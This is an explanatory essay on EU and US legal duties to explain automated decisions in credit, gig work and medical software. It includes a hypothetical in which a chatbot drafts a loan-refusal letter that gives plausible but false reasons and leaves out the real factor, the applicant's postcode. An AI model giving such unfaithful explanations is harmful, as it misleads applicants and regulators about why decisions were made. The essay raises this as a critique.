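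Article 86 is unclear about cases like the bank's, in which the model recommended refusal because of the postcode and the officer agreed because the applicant's salary looked modest. The bank might truthfully reply that the model had recommended refusal, that an officer had reviewed the recommendation and that the main element of her decision was insufficient income. The bank may also have to find out and disclose why the model recommended refusal, depending on how courts interpret the system's "role". Unlike the Court of Justice's ruling on the GDPR, Article 86 does not expressly require an account of the logic the system applied.

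It is also uncertain when anyone will be able to use the right. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. It does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and has applied since 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable.

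This may make little difference in practice. The EU has postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which determines which systems count as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can yet ask for an explanation under Article 86. A court might disagree, since Annex III already lists the systems concerned.

Some systems may remain outside the right for longer. Legal 500 notes that a high-risk system in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities have special rules. If the bank starts using its model in 2026 and never significantly changes its design, the applicant may have to rely on the GDPR even after 2027. Banks do update their models, but they could delay an update to avoid the new duties.

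### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. The case began in France, where a human rights organisation complained on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions.

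The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decision-making, though this was apparently a smaller part of the finding. The Board's summary cites Article 13, which covers what companies must tell people when collecting their data, and not Article 15, under which CK asked for her explanation. Article 13 requires a company both to disclose that it makes automated decisions and to give meaningful information about their logic, and the summary does not specify which of these Uber failed to do. The case is therefore not a clear example of a fine for refusing to explain a decision to someone who asked.

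CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority's account, emphasizes "the complete absence of human intervention". According to the trade publication PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the published decision does not divide the fine between automation and missing information. The deputy chair of the Dutch authority said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first, an objection that a good explanation would not have met.

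Uber has appealed the fine. In a news report carried by Euronext, the company denied ever automating permanent deactivations and said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The appeal could reduce or overturn the fine. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, nearly 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or were under legal challenge.

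Other cases have concerned explanations more directly. PPC Land reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations. In April 2026, about eight years after the GDPR took effect, the Dutch authority began consulting on draft guidance about the right to an explanation, including when a company may give a general account and when it must explain the individual case.

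The law on automated decisions may become more permissive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. According to PPC Land, a company could then use a fully automated decision even if a human could have made it. If the duty to explain stayed the same, explanations would become a more important protection, because fewer people could object that no human was involved.

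### Whether partial reasons are worth having

The law requires an account of the procedure actually applied, but tests of language models suggest that a model's explanation of its own decision may not be one. A company could send applicants fluent self-explanations, and a regulator without the means to test them could accept them as compliance. Applicants could then have a right to an explanation without learning how their decisions were made. Using attribution scores instead would not fully solve the problem, because attribution methods can disagree and a company might choose whichever gave the more acceptable reason.

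The best reply to this is that the Court of Justice tied the explanation to the ability to contest a decision, and a person seldom needs a complete account for that. A driver who learns that Uber's software flagged him for a suspected detour can point out that the road was closed without knowing how the software combined this trip with a thousand others. An applicant who learns that the model used her postcode can ask a regulator whether that was allowed. The duty to explain can also help people who never read their explanations, because a company must first find out what its system does and may discover something it has to correct.

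This reply works for an incomplete explanation but not for a false one. If the driver learns of the detour but not of a second, weaker reason for suspicion, he can still contest most of the case against him. But the loan applicant who is falsely told "insufficient income" will send the bank her payslips, and the officer reviewing her complaint will recheck her salary and confirm the refusal. She will have used her right to contest the decision without challenging the real reason, her postcode. She might have been better off with no explanation, since she would then have had to ask for one.

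The objection is therefore strongest against explanations that a company takes from a language model without testing them, and weaker against those based on how the result changes when the company changes the data. The Court suggested that this second kind might be clear enough. A regulator can run the same test, and the GDPR gives it the power to obtain the necessary information from the company.

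Slow enforcement and low awareness may limit how often these rights help people. The federal court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later the Court of Justice was still answering questions about how to enforce that ruling. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a phone contract. In a Dutch survey reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents did not know they had the right to have a human intervene in an automated decision.

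### Effects on adoption

None of these rulings and fines shows whether a duty to explain makes organisations quicker or slower to adopt AI systems. A bank may hesitate to buy a model whose refusals it cannot defend, but it may be more willing to buy one if the law makes clear what it must tell applicants.

Uber's response does not settle the question, because the European Data Protection Board's summary reports that the company has stopped the violations but does not describe how. Uber could have complied with Article 22 by having employees review each deactivation, while still using the software to decide which drivers to examine. A lender could likewise have a loan officer review the model's output before deciding on an application, and so avoid some of the duty to explain automated decisions. Both companies would still be using AI. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025, as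 PPC Land describes it, would require such reviewers to have real authority to overrule the system and to exercise that authority when warranted.

The effect of the GDPR's duty to explain automated decisions would be hard to measure because the regulation began to apply throughout the EU at once, so no member state was left without it for comparison. Researchers could instead compare how quickly lenders adopted automated scoring before and after the SCHUFA ruling, which extended the duty to credit agencies whose scores lenders rely on heavily. They would have to separate the effect of this duty from that of the restriction on automated decisions, since the ruling applied both to such scores.

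## United States rules on credit and medical software

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to offer reasons to almost everyone they turn down, whereas European law mostly leaves it to people to ask for an explanation or complain about one. Another US rule exempts some medical software from regulation as a device if clinicians can review the basis of its advice. Both US rules concern what is legally permitted.

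### The reasons a lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Two years later, Congress required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, partly because this makes discrimination harder to hide. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to send an adverse action notice within 30 days. The notice must state the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

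Regulation B requires the reasons in an adverse action notice to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", as quoted in the law firm WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. It expressly rejects two common evasions, that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards and that she did not reach the qualifying score. An empty reason such as "the application did not meet the criteria for approval" would therefore be unlawful.

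The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. It also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough. The law therefore requires a faithful explanation, but the explanation can be only a few words long and need not be persuasive.

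The lender must still give reasons when a person makes the final decision. If a score leaves an application in a grey area and an employee then refuses it, the commentary requires reasons from both the score and the employee's assessment. The bank from the earlier examples would probably have to disclose both the model's reason and the officer's. Its position under the European AI Act is less clear.

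### A refusal worked out in points

Suppose a lender scores applicants on four factors, adds up the points and refuses anyone below 200. An applicant scores 155. To find the principal reasons, the lender compares her points on each factor with those of a reference applicant:

points lost on a factor = reference applicant's points − applicant's points

The commentary describes two acceptable reference averages, one for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark and one for all applicants. The figures in the table are invented.

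| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Points lost | Average of all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 50 | 5 | 80 | 35 |
| Years in current job | 40 | 47 | 7 | 50 | 10 |
| Record of paying bills | 50 | 60 | 10 | 65 | 15 |
| Postcode | 20 | 45 | 25 | 45 | 25 |
| Total | 155 | 202 | 47 | 240 | 85 |

Compared with people who just passed, she lost most on her postcode, then on her record of paying bills, her years in the job and finally her income. The order becomes income, postcode, bills and years in the job when she is compared with all applicants, although her details and the scoring are the same. Income moves from last to first because this lender's many well-paid applicants raise the overall average, while those who barely pass earn about as much as she does.

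Both rankings are correct because the two methods measure slightly different things, and the lender may use either. A lender that would rather not mention postcodes has some reason to prefer the second, but it would still have to list the postcode, because the commentary forbids omitting a factor that was a principal reason and 25 points is a large loss under either method.

The applicant cannot learn from either ranking how to get the loan. She has 155 points and needs 200. An average income would raise her total to 190, and an average postcode would raise it to 180, so neither change alone would be enough. With both, she would pass with 215. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that lenders might explain how different data would have changed the result, but Regulation B does not require this.

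A lender faces the same choice with a machine-learning model that doesn't assign points. SHAP also measures each factor's contribution against a reference group. For a simple sum of points like this one, it would give the same losses as the table if the lender used all applicants as the reference group. A lender can therefore change the order of its reasons by choosing a different group, without changing the model.

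### A letter from a model that never saw the points

Now suppose an employee gives the same application to a chatbot, says that the lender has refused it and asks for a letter. The chatbot might write:

> We cannot approve your loan because your income is too low for the amount you requested and you have been in your current job for a short time.

When the lender compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed, income and years in the job are the two factors on which she lost the fewest points. The letter omits her postcode, which ranks first or second under both methods, though it reads better than "postcode; record of paying bills".

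Even if the chatbot had guessed the reasons correctly, the lender could not show an examiner where they came from. If the lender stopped scoring income next month, the ranked list would change at once, but a chatbot that saw only the application and the refusal could keep sending the same letter.

A lender could still use a language model to write its notices if it gave the model the ranked reasons and checked that each notice contained exactly those reasons. Leng and colleagues restricted their restaurant explanations in a similar way.

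If the language model made the decision itself, the lender would have no column of points to give it and would have to find the reasons by resubmitting altered applications.

### Two withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. It published the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), after lenders had begun to use models whose decisions they could not explain. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the circular required a company to give precise reasons even if its algorithm prevented it from identifying them. In practice, a lender that could not identify the reasons could not lawfully use the model to refuse credit.

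In the circular, the CFPB also warned about methods that explain a model after the fact, such as LIME and SHAP. Because these methods approximate the model, the CFPB expected lenders to validate the approximation, and noted that this might be impossible for some models.

Circular 2023-03 dealt with the sample form in Regulation B, which lists common reasons for refusing credit next to boxes for the lender to tick. The CFPB said that a lender may not tick the closest reason if the real one is missing from the form. Its example was an algorithm that refuses someone because of her profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be a lawful reason, even if the lender thought the profession mattered because of what people in it earn. "Insufficient income" would describe a refusal based on a postcode even less accurately.

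The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, and applicants can still sue lenders under the Act. But the CFPB's current guidance no longer includes the statement that a complex model is no excuse, so applicants who argue this point in court have less official support.

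Bank supervisors have also loosened their guidance on models. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced 2011 guidance on how banks should develop, test and monitor models. In its announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The new guidance recommends testing whether a model's design is sound and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

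The guidance excludes generative AI because the agencies consider it too new and fast-changing. They plan to ask for public comments on how banks use it. For now, the guidance covers a statistical credit score but not the bank's language model, even though the language model's reasons are harder to verify. Regulation B applies to refusals based on either.

### Apple Card

The Apple Card, which Apple launched with Goldman Sachs in 2019, shows how customers can react when a lender has reasons for its decisions but does not communicate them well. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times the credit limit it gave his wife, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. He wrote that customer service staff blamed the algorithm and could not explain the difference. Apple co-founder Steve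 Wozniak described a similar difference between his limit and his wife's.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the Apple Card and published its report in March 2021. It analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination against women. When the Department asked about individual complaints, the issuing bank could identify the factors behind its decisions, such as income, debt and missed payments. Many couples had assumed that shared finances entitled them to the same credit limit, but the bank assessed each person separately. A spouse who mainly used a card on her partner's account could have less credit history than she expected.

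The Department nevertheless criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency, which it thought had undermined trust in the bank's decisions. This is a regulator's judgment about stated trust, and nobody compared customers who received good explanations with those who received none. A public accusation by well-known people could have damaged trust whatever explanations the bank gave.

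The notice requirement would not have helped many of these customers. Under Regulation B, a lender has generally not taken adverse action against someone who accepts the credit it offers, even if the limit is lower than she hoped. A woman who took the card and then learned that her husband had a higher limit therefore had no right to a statement of reasons.

The card was still widely adopted, despite the damage from the dispute and explanations that the regulator found inadequate. Apple reported more than 12 million users in early 2024, though the number might have been higher without the dispute.

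### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the new law drops the yearly impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

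Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as lending, employment, housing, insurance and health care. After an unfavourable decision, the organisation has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. It must also tell the person how to request details of the system and the data it used, correct false data, and ask for a human review.

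An explanation can describe a system's role in a decision without giving the reason for the system's output. National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) quotes an example from the attorney general's August proposal, in which an employer tells a rejected candidate that an automated score counted as much as the interviewers' scores. The candidate learns how the employer combined the scores but not why the automated one was low.

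Colorado's proposed rules filled this gap by also requiring organisations to give the principal reasons for the outcome in specific terms. An organisation that could not explain those reasons accurately would not comply. The proposal applied to many kinds of decision much the same principle as the credit guidance that the CFPB had withdrawn.

According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), a revised draft in October went further by requiring notices to disclose any score or inference the organisation used, the data behind it and any factor that led to automatic rejection. The draft also presumed that a system had influenced a decision if the person deciding saw the system's recommendation and made the same decision. The bank could not avoid the law merely by having a loan officer agree with the model, though it could try to rebut the presumption.

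Lenders asked how these duties would fit with the notices they already send. Under the Act, one notice can satisfy both federal and Colorado law if it contains everything each requires. In comments to the attorney general, the American Financial Services Association, a trade body for lenders, welcomed the August proposal because it specified what such a notice must contain, but also asked for further alignment with federal law (AFSA, 2026). Financial companies still raised concerns about duplicate or conflicting requirements at a hearing on 26 October (Legal 500, *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate*, 2026).

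Colorado's Department of Law adopted final rules in November 2026, and their details may differ from the October draft. The final rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. The attorney general still had to issue a formal opinion before the rules could be filed and published.

Enforcement may start after the law takes effect. The AI company xAI has sued to block the law and, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court for an injunction. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court has ruled on that request. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so a rejected applicant cannot sue over a missing or false reason, although she can under federal credit law.

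### Advice that a clinician can review

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review requires a reviewer who looks at the primary evidence, knows the principal factors behind the system's output and does not simply accept it. Federal law has used a similar idea for medical software since 2016, when Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act. Software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

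1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them.

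A program might recommend a lower dose of a drug because the patient's kidneys are working poorly, and show both the test result and the guideline that links kidney function to dose. The doctor can check both and reach the recommendation herself. If the program showed only the new dose, she would have to trust it, and the exemption would not apply. MYCIN could print the rules behind its conclusions, so it would probably have met the fourth condition.

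In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on how it applies the test. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how its logic works and what data and studies support it. The software should also alert the clinician if relevant patient information is missing. The FDA has treated software for urgent decisions as unsuited to the exemption, because a clinician in a hurry may not have time to review anything.

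The FDA's 2022 guidance expected exempt software to offer clinicians several options. Under the 2026 revision, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. These include the fourth condition, which requires that clinicians can see the basis of the recommendation.

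Credit law requires a traceable reason, but a reviewable basis for a medical recommendation can be useful even if it isn't faithful to how the software reached that recommendation, because the doctor checks it against the patient's results and the guideline. However, the FDA also recommends that developers describe how their software's logic works, which would be hard for the developer of a language model.

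The test also depends on what the software allows and what its developer intends, not on what clinicians do with it. A doctor may never open a guideline that is available on her screen. In several experiments, health professionals followed wrong advice even though they had what they needed to question it.

### Devices that show results instead of reasons

Software that analyses images fails the first condition, even if it gives good explanations for its output. The dermatology and X-ray systems in the earlier experiments would therefore count as devices if companies sold them for clinical use. Their developers would need evidence that the systems are safe and effective for their purpose.

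In January 2025 the FDA announced that it had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices. Most were for radiology, and most reached the market through the 510(k) route, under which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with moderate risk can use the De Novo route. Neither route generally requires the device to give a reason for each output.

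The FDA authorised IDx-DR by the De Novo route in April 2018. The software examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. If the photographs are usable, it reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that she does not and should return for another test in 12 months. It does not explain individual results, and no specialist has to confirm them.

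The FDA based its decision on a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. According to its announcement, the software correctly identified 87.4 per cent of patients with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5 per cent of those without it. It would therefore miss about 13 of every 100 patients who needed a specialist and refer 10 or 11 of every 100 who did not. These error rates do not show whether a particular patient's result is correct.

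The FDA had also authorised ContaCT two months earlier. This software checks brain scans for signs of a blocked artery and alerts a specialist, who then examines the scan herself. The evidence covered how well the software found blockages and how quickly it notified specialists. An early alert is useful even if the software does not explain how it recognised the blockage, which fits the citizens' juries' preference for accuracy in stroke care.

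Performance evidence suits retinopathy software because researchers can compare its result with an expert reading of the same patient's eyes. A lender cannot check its refusals this way because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A highly accurate credit model could also rely on a factor that the law prohibits, and its overall accuracy would not reveal this. These differences give lawmakers a reason to require explanations for credit decisions but not for eye tests.

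### What each regime rewards

Credit law favors reasons that the lender can trace to its calculation. A lender that uses a readable scorecard can produce such reasons easily, while one that uses a language model has to run experiments on the model. A more fluent letter gives the lender no legal benefit. Traceable reasons have less of an advantage if nobody checks them.

Clinical software can be exempt from device regulation when its advice comes with a basis that a professional can examine. This is the only one of the three arrangements in which a better explanation can directly make a system easier to bring to market. A developer can still choose not to explain, accept regulation and compete on measured performance, as the makers of IDx-DR had to.

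US institutions therefore accept some AI medical devices that do not explain themselves in words. In credit, the law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone, but the lender's staff can write those reasons from a purely numerical score.
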